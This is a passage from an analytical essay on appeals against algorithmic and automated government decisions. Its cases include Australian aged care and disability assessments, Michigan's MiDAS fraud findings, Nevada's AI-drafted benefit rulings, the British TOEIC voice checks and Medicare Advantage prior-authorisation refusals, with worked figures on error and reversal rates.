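Three days later the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with the governing Labor party opposed. The date comes from *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), a press release by the Greens, who co-sponsored the bill. Under the bill, decision notices would explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm had got it wrong could have a reassessment. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the override would apply where the assessor thinks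 the tool has under-identified someone's needs or priority. That covers the complaints people make, but because assessors could raise awards that were too low and not reduce those that were too high, the total cost would go up even if they were perfectly accurate.

Rae promised a different solution the same day. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the government would consult over the winter and then design its own form of intervention for contested decisions. The government has since added an escalation pathway for complex cases. Assessors can use it to change the tool's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called the pathway sensible but asked for clearer ways to appeal.

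The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an official who monitors the system, raised a wider objection that July in a submission to a Senate committee. *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the tool's aim of consistency is legitimate, but argues that in practice the program's settings also ration access. It is equally critical of making people complain to enforce their rights, because complaining is hardest for people who are frail, traumatised or alone. The Statement of Rights in the Aged Care Act imposes duties only on the companies and charities that provide care, and no equivalent duty binds the government when it sets the formula.

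In October the Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only noted this and pointed to its narrower pathway. The Ombudsman also found that the department had ignored two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful debt-recovery scheme. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. If they could, an adviser could work out which answer had put a client in a lower class, which the client needs to know before asking for a reassessment.

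The committee that received the submission also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, in an interim report issued in November. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, sensibly cautions that an override does not repair the formula. An override helps only if the assessor notices the problem and is willing to act on it, while a better formula also helps people whose assessor is tired or new to the job. The government has budgeted $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms, and a separate independent review should report in the first half of 2027.

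The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Who it helps will depend on what counts as exceptional. The route may suit a person with a rare disease that no formula could anticipate. But if the tool undercounts frailty, it harms ordinary aged care applicants, and a reviewer who interprets "exceptional" strictly will turn most of them away.

### Replacement assessments in the disability scheme

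Australia is preparing a similar arrangement for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. Until now, officials have decided which supports in a person's plan are justified, and people who disagree have been able to dispute a particular support, such as the number of hours of help with meals. Under the new planning model, an assessor carries out a Support Needs Assessment, and an official then uses a method fixed in rules to turn the assessment into a total budget.

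The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) describes how this affects appeals. An appeal still goes to an internal review, then to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that decides cases afresh. The reviewer's task changes to considering whether the assessment captured the person's needs, whether the official applied the budget method correctly, and some decisions about how the person may use the money. Nobody can appeal against the assessment separately, but the reviewer or the tribunal can order a replacement for all or part of it. The replacement may find greater, lesser or the same needs.

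The government's reason is that the lack of a standard way to record what support a person needs has led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes at the tribunal. It also considers the present system difficult, costly and slow. This argument is serious because two people with the same disability may get very different plans if one has a more generous planner, and appeals about individual supports help mainly those with the energy to argue item by item.

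But the number of disputes is a poor test of whether the new model has succeeded. If the law removes the ground for most appeals, appeals will fall whether or not the budgets are right.

Whether a replacement assessment is a good appeal depends on how much assessors vary and what their shared method misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man's needs justify a budget of $60,000 a year, and that assessments follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $6,000, so about two-thirds fall within $6,000 of it. The last column of the table shows the results under a different rule, in which the higher of the two budgets always stands.

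| First budget | Chance that the replacement is lower | Average change if the replacement stands | Average change if the higher one stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54,000 (too low) | 16% | +$6,000 | +$6,500 |
| $60,000 (right) | 50% | 0 | +$2,400 |
| $66,000 (too high) | 84% | −$6,000 | +$500 |

In theory, the government's rule separates people whose budgets are too low, who can expect to gain by appealing, from people whose budgets are too high, who would be wise not to appeal. Shavell's account of appeals relies on this kind of separation. Under the other rule, budgets drift upwards, as awards would if reruns could never lower them. However, the separation works only if people know roughly whether their budget is too low or too high. Someone who depends on their budget to get out of bed may also not accept a 16% risk of losing part of it, even when their case is strong. Replacing only part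 of an assessment would reduce that risk if they could choose which part.

The table assumes that assessments are right on average. Suppose instead that the questions miss the fact that he can't safely be alone at night, which should add $10,000 a year to his budget. His first budget and its replacement will both come out at around $50,000, because the second assessor asks the same questions. The tribunal can find that the assessment did not capture his needs. But it has only the powers of the official whose decision it reviews, so it has to apply the budget method even if that method doesn't account for the missing need. A right to argue about the night support itself would have solved his problem directly.

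A replacement assessment can catch errors caused by wrong facts or a careless assessor, but not a flaw in the method. A sensible safeguard would be to let the reviewer depart from the budget in a few cases and publish every departure, so that the people who write the rules could see where the method fails. The rules will determine when a replacement assessment must take place.

In June 2026 the disability ministers of every state and territory warned against the government's legislation for the wider changes, and almost every witness at a Senate inquiry wanted it amended or abandoned, according to HelloCare's *States and territories turn on Albanese's NDIS overhaul as inquiry wraps up* (2026). They objected mainly to the plan to remove or divert about 350,000 people from the scheme by 2031, part of a drive to cut $38 billion. This is separate from how appeals should work, but it explains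 why people suspect that a standard method is a way to lower budgets. Parliament passed a law on the scheme in August, and the government now says the new planning model will start in April 2027, not in mid-2026 as the January fact sheet had said.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan used a system called MiDAS from 2013 to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. Unlike both Australian systems, which begin with a visit or a conversation, MiDAS often reached its conclusion without either. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and their employers had reported. Federal judges described the process, as the plaintiffs alleged it, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the system found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking. If no answer came within ten days, it concluded that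 the claimant had deliberately lied. The state could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take it from wages and tax refunds.

Many of the mismatches came from averaging. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the system could spread it evenly over the weeks, as Robodebt did with annual income. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Spread evenly, his pay comes to $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden earnings in the eight weeks when he had none.

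The agency later had staff review its fraud findings. In a first check of 22,427 cases, staff cleared 93% of the people accused. The wider review produced the error rates Huq cites, about 85% for automated findings and 44% where officials played some part.

MiDAS had two faults that reinforced each other. The earnings in its files were wrong, and its rule treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent. A rerun would have returned the same accusation, and a second model given the same spread-out earnings and unanswered questionnaire would have done little better. A person who phoned the claimant or asked the employer for weekly pay before accusing anyone would have caught the error. The 44% figure shows that adding an official is not enough, because an official who sees only a mismatch and an unanswered form has no more evidence than the program had.

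MiDAS is also a poor example for Huq's argument that people who review machine decisions may create as many errors as they correct, because that argument depends on the machine being right most of the time. Of the 40,195 automated findings, about 34,000 were wrong and 6,000 were right. If the invented agency's blind official had reviewed them all, and had overturned 75% of the wrong ones and 14% of the right ones, she would have corrected about 25,600 and wrongly cleared about 840. Her rates were invented for a different kind of claim, but they would have to be much worse before the review did more harm than good. When a sample shows that a system is mostly wrong, the agency should stop it and reopen every case, because an appeal process that waits for people to come forward will miss most of them.

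The courts took years to provide a remedy. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek money from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement. Split equally among about 34,000 people, some of whom had gone through bankruptcy, that would be less than $600 each.

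### Nevada's drafts of appeal rulings

Nevada's plan uses a language model at the appeal stage, whereas in Michigan a program made the first decision. People who disagree with a decision on unemployment benefits can have a hearing before a referee, who takes testimony from the worker and the employer. The state arranged for a Google model to read the hearing transcript and the documents, compare them with the law and earlier rulings, and draft a decision for the referee. The model could give a different answer if it were rerun. Gizmodo reported the plan in September 2024, when the state expected to start using the tool within months. The state wanted to clear a backlog of appeals that had built up during the pandemic.

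The main safeguard is that a referee reviews each draft, and the head of the state's employment department said that no ruling written by AI would go out without human review. The state also planned a committee to watch for invented facts and bias.

Unlike many human reviewers, the referee has the power to decide the case and has heard the witnesses herself, so she may notice at once if the draft says the worker resigned when he testified that his manager had sent him home. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people on low incomes, told Gizmodo that the tool would save the hoped-for time only if the review were cursory. A 45-minute hearing produces a transcript of about 6,000 words, which takes over 20 minutes to read, so a referee who finishes in five minutes is relying on her memory of the hearing or on the draft. That might be enough on the same afternoon, but after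 two weeks and thirty other hearings, she will probably remember the draft's version.

Several kinds of error could get into a ruling this way. The transcript may be wrong because speech software mishears people, or the model may mix up two dates. The model may also misread a rule the same way in every case, for example by treating anyone who walked out as having resigned. Or the case may be close, and another run might have produced an equally persuasive draft for the other side, as happened when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme reran models on split appeals. The referee sees only one draft and can't tell whether a rerun would have contradicted it.

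If the referee misses a mistake, it is hard to correct. The case can go to a board of review and then to court, but under Nevada law the court must accept the board's findings of fact if there is evidence for them and no fraud. The judge can correct a misreading of the law. But if the draft relies on the wrong one of two conflicting accounts, there will usually be some evidence for that account, and the finding will stand. Nevada wants to save time at the referee's hearing, which is the best chance to get the facts right.

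A small change to the order of work would remove much of the risk. The referee could record her findings and the outcome in a few lines straight after the hearing, and the model could then write them up with the relevant law. She would decide before any draft could influence her, and would still keep most of the time saved on writing. The state could also run the model several times on the transcript, without her findings, and have a second referee look at cases where most runs disagreed with her. The reruns would check her decision at a cost of a few cents, and the claimant would still have been heard by a person.

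## Immigration systems and their appeals

The usual argument for letting a model decide is that human deciders are inconsistent, and some of the best evidence for that comes from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the judges' decisions, and 4,215 by federal appeal courts. Clerks assign cases at random within an office, so colleagues should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. If colleagues' grant rates for applicants from the same country differ widely, the difference comes mostly from the adjudicators.

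In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. If those two judges had heard the same cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of them. Two runs of the invented agency's model disagree about 6% of claims. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68%.

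The gaps between judges have persisted. TRAC, a research project that publishes court data, reported in November 2025 that one San Francisco judge had granted 97.1% of claims over about six years. The lowest rate in the same court was 4.8%, according to a summary of the data by the law firm Cohen, Tucker & Ades, and rates among New York's judges ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. TRAC cautions that a judge's rate also depends on factors outside the judge's control, such as how many applicants are in detention, so the extremes exaggerate the effect of temperament.

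### What a consistent model would fix

With a pinned model, every Colombian asylum seeker in Miami would in effect have the same judge, but the study doesn't show whether that judge should resemble the one who granted asylum in 5% of cases or the one who granted it in 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected quotas because an office's average grant rate might itself be too high or too low. A model trained on past decisions would learn some blend of the judges' approaches, which might also be too generous or too strict.

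Judges can agree with one another more often without deciding more accurately. They granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). By June 2026 the rate was 5.5%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Two judges can disagree about a claim only if one of them would grant it, so a lower grant rate leaves less room for disagreement. By the formula for self-agreement, two judges picked at random could have disagreed about at most 47% of cases at the 2024 rate, and about 10% at the 2026 rate. Judges may well agree more than they used to, but that doesn't show whether the 94% who lost deserved to.

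Part of the fall in asylum approvals comes from changes in the law. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on an asylum lawyer's blog, attributes most of it to two rule changes for people who arrived at the Mexican border, the first made under the Biden administration. Another part comes from changes among the judges. Of 735 judges, 279 were fired or resigned in two years. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the last six years, three-quarters now refuse a larger share than they did at the start.

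The other quarter did not. A government that wants more refusals from human judges has to replace them or persuade them, and some will not be persuaded. With a model, it can rewrite the instructions and change every decision the model makes from the next morning. That helps when the old instructions were unlawful, but it is dangerous because a government can introduce unlawful instructions just as quickly.

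Immigration systems can reduce the spread between deciders without a model. In the late 1990s Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board began to look for countries whose applicants' grant rates differed by more than 30 percentage points between its regional offices. For each one, it checked whether its information on the country was current and got the deciders to discuss their cases. The number of countries with a large gap fell from more than ten to one or two. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues made a similar suggestion for the United States, that the most and least generous judges sit on a few cases together. They also wanted the appeal board to stop letting single members decide asylum cases, and to answer each appellant's arguments in writing so that people who lost would know someone had heard them. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes the response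 of the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who warned against drastic remedies and argued that some inconsistency is worth accepting.

### Voice recognition and the British English tests

The trouble in the British affair over English tests came from applying a single check to tens of thousands of people at once. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama showed organised cheating at two centres that ran TOEIC, a test that many students and workers took to get a visa. Stand-ins, known as proxies, took the speaking part for paying candidates. ETS, the American organisation that set the test, then searched its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one name.

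The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) describes the two stages of the search. Voice-recognition software checked 66,471 tests and found a possible match in 58,464, or 88%. Two trained listeners then checked each match independently. They confirmed 58% and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS also looked at the pattern of results in each test centre and recategorised some tests to fit it. In the end it classed 33,663 British tests as "invalid", meaning that it was sure of cheating, and 22,476 as "questionable", and cleared 2,222.

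The Home Office, which runs British immigration, cancelled the visas of people with invalid results and didn't let them retake the test. People with questionable results kept their visas but had to sit a new test and attend an interview to extend them. In all, the department cancelled or refused permission to stay in more than 40,000 cases, according to Williams (2026) in the High Court judgment *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office*.

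The human listeners rejected about two in five of the software's matches, so their check had a real effect. But the review was not blind, because they knew the software had already found a match. Nineteen staff with experience of voice checks began the work, and ETS brought in about 70 more to handle the volume, with a training event and an experienced colleague to help them. ETS had never used the technology on this test and ran no pilot or control group.

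The error rate therefore had to be guessed. In 2015 an expert for the National Union of Students suggested that the software might be wrong in 1% to 20% of cases and listeners in up to 30%, and that up to 2,000 people might be innocent. Multiplying 33,663 by 20% and then by 30% gives roughly that number, but this assumes that the two checks fail independently. Two voices that sound alike to the software may well sound alike to a listener too, which would make the number higher. In 2016 an expert for the Home Office put the errors well below 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test and assumed that the listeners had removed most of those errors. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used, and neither heard more than a few recordings.

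The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found 100 "invalid" speaking tests with scores too low for a student visa, even though professional stand-ins had supposedly taken them. ETS had also listed some 6,000 people as British nationals, but none of them matched a British citizen in Home Office records. The Home Office had not looked into whether ETS had accused the wrong people.

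### What the accused could get hold of

At first ETS released no recordings, and one student learned that it destroyed exam data after two years. Later it gave people the short clips it had used for the voice check, in a converted format and without the original time, date and place stamps. Lawyers for some of the students complained that they never got the full recordings.

Some students listened to their clips and heard a stranger's voice. This could mean that a proxy had taken the test, or that someone had attached the wrong file to an honest candidate's name. Bank records could be inconclusive too. One man had taken his test in London, but the Home Office's letter said he had taken it in Leicester on the same day. His bank records placed him in London, but officials told him that he could still have used a proxy there.

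The courts came to find the evidence more convincing over time. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the immigration tribunal, found that the Home Office's evidence was only narrowly enough to require an answer, and it ruled for both appellants. This was before ETS began to release recordings. In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal had heard more about how ETS worked and found the evidence "amply sufficient" unless the appellant could undermine it. The judges put false matches at 1%, or possibly 3%. They treated a mix-up of files as a theoretical possibility, because nobody had found one and a fraudulent test centre would take care to credit its paying customers.

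They argued mainly that an accusation that a respected test provider's centres sold fake results would normally need a lot of proof, but here everyone knew that thousands of people had cheated, so it was much more plausible that any one candidate had. This reasoning is sound for the group but weak for candidates who didn't cheat. If ETS was wrong about 1% to 3% of the results it called invalid, that is roughly 340 to 1,000 tests, and a tribunal that gives the match the same heavy weight in every appeal will tend to find against those people each time.

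The tribunal answered that an individual hearing can pick out the exceptions, and the two cases it decided show how. DK said that ten to twelve people were at his test, but the records showed 27, of whom 20 had used a proxy. He had also asked for a centre near his home in south-east London, yet travelled across the city to one in Watford. RK denied taking any test in June 2012, but could not explain how the Home Office received a better result from that date to replace her earlier one. Both lost their appeals. The judges could test these accounts only because the appellants gave evidence in person. For several years many of the accused had to leave the country before they could appeal, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals did not protect people's rights well enough without oral testimony.

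### How the appeals ended

By March 2019 the first-tier tribunal had received about 12,500 appeals from people with a TOEIC flag on their record. The table shows the appeals that the tribunal heard and decided.

| ETS's label for the test | Home Office won | Individual won | Individual's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 3,399 | 2,664 | 44% |
| Questionable | 2,054 | 972 | 32% |
| Cleared | 110 | 78 | 41% |

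In the last row, people whose tests ETS had cleared won almost as often as people it had accused of cheating. Many of the cases were therefore decided on grounds other than the voice check, and the reversal rate doesn't measure how accurate the check was. Parliament had removed students' ordinary right of appeal in 2014, and most of them could appeal only on human rights grounds. In 28 appeals from May 2018, nearly everyone who won had a British child or spouse.

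The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing appeals only once, for 385 cases up to September 2016. In 17% the tribunal believed that the person had taken the test honestly, and in 57% the department had failed to prove cheating. Most of these cases were heard before the courts settled how to treat the evidence. Nobody can say how many of the people who won later were innocent, because the department kept no record of why it lost those cases.

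By then at least 11,356 flagged people had left the country, though not all because of the test. About 2,500 of them had been forcibly removed. Migrant Voice, a charity, told the auditors that some students had spent more than £40,000 on their cases.

### Nobody could repeat the check

Rerunning the ETS check would require the original recordings, the software's name and version, its settings and the listeners' notes. The Home Office had none of these. It sent five officials, none of them experts in the technology, to America to hear a few recordings, and then relied on ETS's lists. Tribunals have since had to decide how far to trust a single run of the check.

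Even a perfect rerun could only have shown whether the software reliably matched the voice in a clip to a voice in other tests. Different software from another supplier could have tested that better. Neither could have shown whose clip it was, because both would have started from the same file under the same name. Finding that out would have required the original files with their time stamps and a record of who had handled them.

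The affair is still in the courts. In June 2026 Williams considered claims for damages by three men. Two had won their appeals years earlier, but the Home Office wanted to argue again that they had cheated, relying on the Upper Tribunal's later rulings. She held that it could not, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences*.

The third man, Mosaraf Hossain, never got a ruling. In November 2019, the day before his hearing, the Home Office granted him permission to stay for two and a half years, which ended the tribunal's power to hear the case. He came anyway with his lawyer, hoping the judge would take his evidence and clear his name, but the hearing did not go ahead. Before he got permission to stay, he had been unable to visit his wife in Bangladesh. She died of Covid in 2021. An agency can end an appeal by giving the person what they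 applied for, which is usually welcome, but if the refusal also contained an accusation, that accusation may remain unresolved.

According to the Home Office's *Implementing Appeal Educational Testing Service ETS casework instruction* (2026), someone who clears themselves of cheating but loses the human rights claim gets only six months' permission to stay, and only if the cheating allegation was the sole ground for the refusal.

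### The American student records

In spring 2025, after a database search, the US government ended thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the system that schools and officials use to track students' immigration status. Between 10 and 20 federal employees and some contractors spent two to three weeks running just under 1.3 million students' names through the National Crime Information Center's database. Andre Watson, the official whose staff did the work, described it to Judge Ana Reyes at a hearing that April (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025).

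The database covers people the police have arrested but never charged, people whose cases a court dismissed, and missing persons. The search produced more than 16,000 hits, and the staff cut them to about 6,400 by removing those where, for example, two people shared a name. They sent the list to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas and told the immigration service to end the records of everyone on it, including students whose visas had already expired. A visa only governs entry, so its expiry does not end a student's right to remain.

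Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. But *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, notes that it remains unclear whether this review spared anyone. The speed of the decisions suggests it spared few. In the batch that included Akshar Patel, the student who had brought the case, officials took 15 minutes to order the end of his record and hundreds of others, according to a CNN report on the site of the broadcaster KION. That would be three seconds each for a batch of 300. Patel's entry came from a reckless driving charge that a judge had dismissed, and he had disclosed the incident in his visa application. A lawyer for about 125 of the students told the court that none of them had received advance notice.

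Students had practically no way to appeal, so they went to court and filed dozens of lawsuits. Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reports the government's argument that ending a record did not end a student's legal status and was only meant as a "red flag" for universities. Reyes pointed out that officials could have written to the universities instead. In late April, after losing repeatedly, the government said it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reports that in May another federal judge, Jeffrey White, barred the government from ending the records again on the same basis. He applied the order to students across the country because they were all in a similar position.

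The student cases took weeks to undo, while the English-test cases have taken twelve years, because the errors were of different kinds. The search correctly found that Patel had an entry in the database. The mistake was treating that entry as a reason to end his record. White noted, in a passage that Reason quotes, that by regulation a student loses status over a conviction only if the crime was violent and carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Rerunning the search would have returned the same entry, but a court could see the mistake from an hour of testimony and correct it for everybody with one order. In the English-test cases, the rule was sound, since cheating is a good reason to cancel a visa. The dispute was over who had cheated, which no single order could settle for 33,663 tests.

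### Automating only the approvals

Some immigration systems limit the errors that reach an appeal by letting software approve applications but not refuse them. Canada's immigration department began doing this in 2018 for visitor visa applications from China and India, and later extended it to the rest of the world. A program trained on past cases picks out straightforward applications and approves them on eligibility, but an officer still checks for security or criminal problems. The program never recommends a refusal, and an officer decides the remaining applications on their merits.

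If the invented agency copied this design, the model's 5,800 grants would stand and officials would decide the other 4,200 claims. Huq's objection applies here because officials would review every refusal, producing 450 corrections and 504 wrong grants. At three hours a file, the review would take 12,600 hours instead of 1,800, and it would mostly benefit people who would never have appealed. To keep the review blind, the agency would again have to mix in some claims that the model had approved.

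Software can influence a refusal even when an officer makes the decision. Canadian visa officers use a tool called Chinook, which lays out applicants' details in a spreadsheet and helps draft refusal notes. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant argued that the software had decided his case. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision using input assembled by software, and held that the court's task was to ask whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not artificial intelligence had been used. Judges therefore do not have to investigate the software in every case, but applicants have to find fault with the officer's reasons, and there may be little to fault if those reasons consist of standard phrases.

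In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022), the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a law under which police units screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of every six people the screening flagged turned out to be false matches when an official checked. The Court required an individual review of every match by non-automated means, which rules out using a second model. States must write down clear rules for these reviews, and the Court said that officials should prefer the result of the review to the computer's.

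The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention. It worried that nobody would be able to tell why such a program had flagged someone, who would then have no effective way to challenge it in court. As with the French court's conditions, keeping a language model to one fixed version might meet the objection about changing criteria but not the one about unexplained flags, because the reasons the model writes for a decision may not be what produced it.

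ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, also lets software approve applications but leaves refusals to officials. The software compares each application with police and migration databases and with a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, it issues the authorisation automatically. If there is a match, staff first check that it concerns the right person, and an official in one of the member states then decides. The regulation forbids that official to refuse automatically because of a risk indicator. Anyone refused can appeal in the country that made the decision. The European Commission's 2025 timetable put the start in the last quarter of 2026, so it isn't yet known how well these appeals will work.

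### British tools that recommend and summarise

The Home Office uses a tool called IPIC, short for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, to recommend which people its enforcement staff should act on. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International in 2024 showed that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. Nevada's plan for benefit appeals has the same imbalance.

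The department has also tried language models on asylum claims. One tool summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, and another searches the department's guidance on conditions in different countries. Its 2025 evaluation found that the summaries saved about 23 minutes a case and the searches about 37. It also found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed these from the pilot. That was right for the applicants, but it meant the pilot could not show how often a caseworker would have noticed a bad summary.

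An error in an interview summary can do harm that is hard to undo on appeal. Suppose a woman says in her interview that soldiers came to her house twice, once before her brother's arrest and once after, and the summary mentions only one visit. If she describes two visits at a later interview, the caseworker may conclude that she has changed her story and refuse her for that reason. The refusal letter would say only that her account was inconsistent. On appeal, her lawyer would need both the transcript and the summary to see where the inconsistency came from, so the department should keep the summary with the file and disclose it.

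Reruns would be useful for testing a summariser before the department adopts it, but not for deciding her appeal. The department could run each of a few hundred old transcripts through the tool ten times and have caseworkers mark the summaries that left out or altered an important fact. If three of the ten summaries left out the second visit, the department would know that the tool drops such facts by chance, but if all ten left it out, only a person reading the transcript would catch the omission.

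## Wrong decisions that nobody appeals

An appeal corrects only decisions that someone disputes, no matter who hears it. In the invented agency, 360 of the 600 wrongly refused carers never appeal, so even a perfect reviewer would leave most of the wrong refusals in place. The 400 people who were wrongly approved have no reason to appeal. The agency has to look for the errors that nobody appeals itself.

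### Who appeals

Some of the fullest figures come from American health insurance. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a version of Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people. They require advance approval, called prior authorisation, for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed against only 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers changed 80.7% of the appealed decisions at least in part. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't show which refusals involved it.

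KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, for 2025, but covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. Those insurers refused 12% of Medicare Advantage requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The lower reversal rate may come from the narrower coverage, so it is poor evidence of a change. Insurers had to publish percentages but not counts, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% may have had no appeals.

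The invented agency's appeal rates, 40% of the wrongly refused and 10% of the rightly refused, rest on the assumption that people can often tell when a decision is wrong and have the means to act on it. In *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, Hausman (2016) examined why the Board of Immigration Appeals had not evened out the differences between American immigration judges, and found that many of the people with most to complain about never appealed. According to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015), he tracked more than 2 million cases from the early 1990s to 2014 and studied people the government had not detained. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, yet the Board was no more likely to reverse them.

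This happened because harsher judges were also less patient. In some courts, impatient judges ended cases months or even years sooner. A lawyer costs thousands of dollars, and people need time to raise the money or find someone cheaper. Those whose cases ended quickly never found a lawyer, and people without lawyers rarely appealed.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases, and one orders 300 people deported while the other orders 900. If 100 people from each group have lawyers and appeal, and the Board of Immigration Appeals reverses ten orders from each judge, both judges have a reversal rate of 10%. The appeal statistics would not show that the second judge ordered 600 more people deported.

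The Board's own rule made this worse. When a judge refused someone more time, the Board would reverse the refusal only if the person showed that it had caused real harm and affected the outcome. But as Hausman points out, the people harmed least by a refusal are those who can later produce the evidence they were unable to present at the hearing. He suggested that the Board consider only whether the person had acted reasonably, how much trouble the delay would cause the court and how many delays the person had already had.

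A benefits agency could create a similar problem by using a fast model. When officials took two months to decide a claim, a carer could use the wait to find an adviser. If a model refuses the claim within an hour, the time limit for an appeal starts before she has spoken to anyone. The model may also be more likely to misread a badly written claim, and people who struggle to write a claim will struggle to write an appeal. If the agency's appeal rates were reversed, so that 10% of wrongly refused claimants and 40% of rightly refused claimants appealed, its blind official would correct 45 wrong refusals and make about 200 wrong grants.

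### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, and let a and b be the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal. As before, q is the chance that the reviewer overturns a wrong refusal and r the chance that she overturns a correct one. Then

reversal rate = (w·a·q + (1 − w)·b·r) / (w·a + (1 − w)·b).

Only w describes the first decisions. In the invented agency, w is 14%, but the reversal rate for the same 600 appeals depends on who reviews them. It is 14% if the model reruns them, 19% if an official defers to the model half the time, 23% if a second model shares half of the first one's errors, and 38% if a blind official decides. The rerun's rate matches w only by coincidence. If people who were rightly refused also appealed 40% of the time, the blind official's reversal rate would drop from 38% to 23%, even though the model's decisions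 were the same.

Appeal figures alone put very loose limits on w. If the insurers' decisions on appeal in 2024 were all correct, at least 9% of their refusals were wrong, because they overturned that share on appeal. If every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share would be 98%.

A random sample narrows this range a great deal. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors read the medical records for some. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed.

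The two figures are compatible. Doctors will mostly appeal when they expect to win, and they can add a document that was missing the first time, so a patient may win even if the refusal was reasonable given what the file contained. KFF gives missing documents as one possible reason for the high reversal rates. But by the definition used for the carer, a refusal based on a missing page is still wrong if the person meets the conditions. An audit that reads only the file can therefore find too few errors, while the reversal rate suggests far too many. In some of the sampled cases, the insurer had said the documents were insufficient, but the reviewers found that the existing records were enough.

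Reversal rates are also misleading for comparing different kinds of decision. In June 2026 the inspector general published figures on three kinds of care that people may need after a hospital stay. The table combines numbers from summaries by PALTmed (2026), a professional association for long-term care; Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*; and KFF. The last column is the product of the other three.

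| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | Refusals overturned on appeal, per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 2 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | about a third | 43% | 8 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | about a third | 36% | 8 |

Nursing facility refusals had by far the highest reversal rate on appeal, but the share of all requests that ended in a reversal was four times as high for rehabilitation and hospital care. The inspector general still had good reason to worry about the nursing facility refusals that nobody appealed. Since insurers reversed their decision in 95% of appeals, many of the people who didn't appeal would probably have won too.

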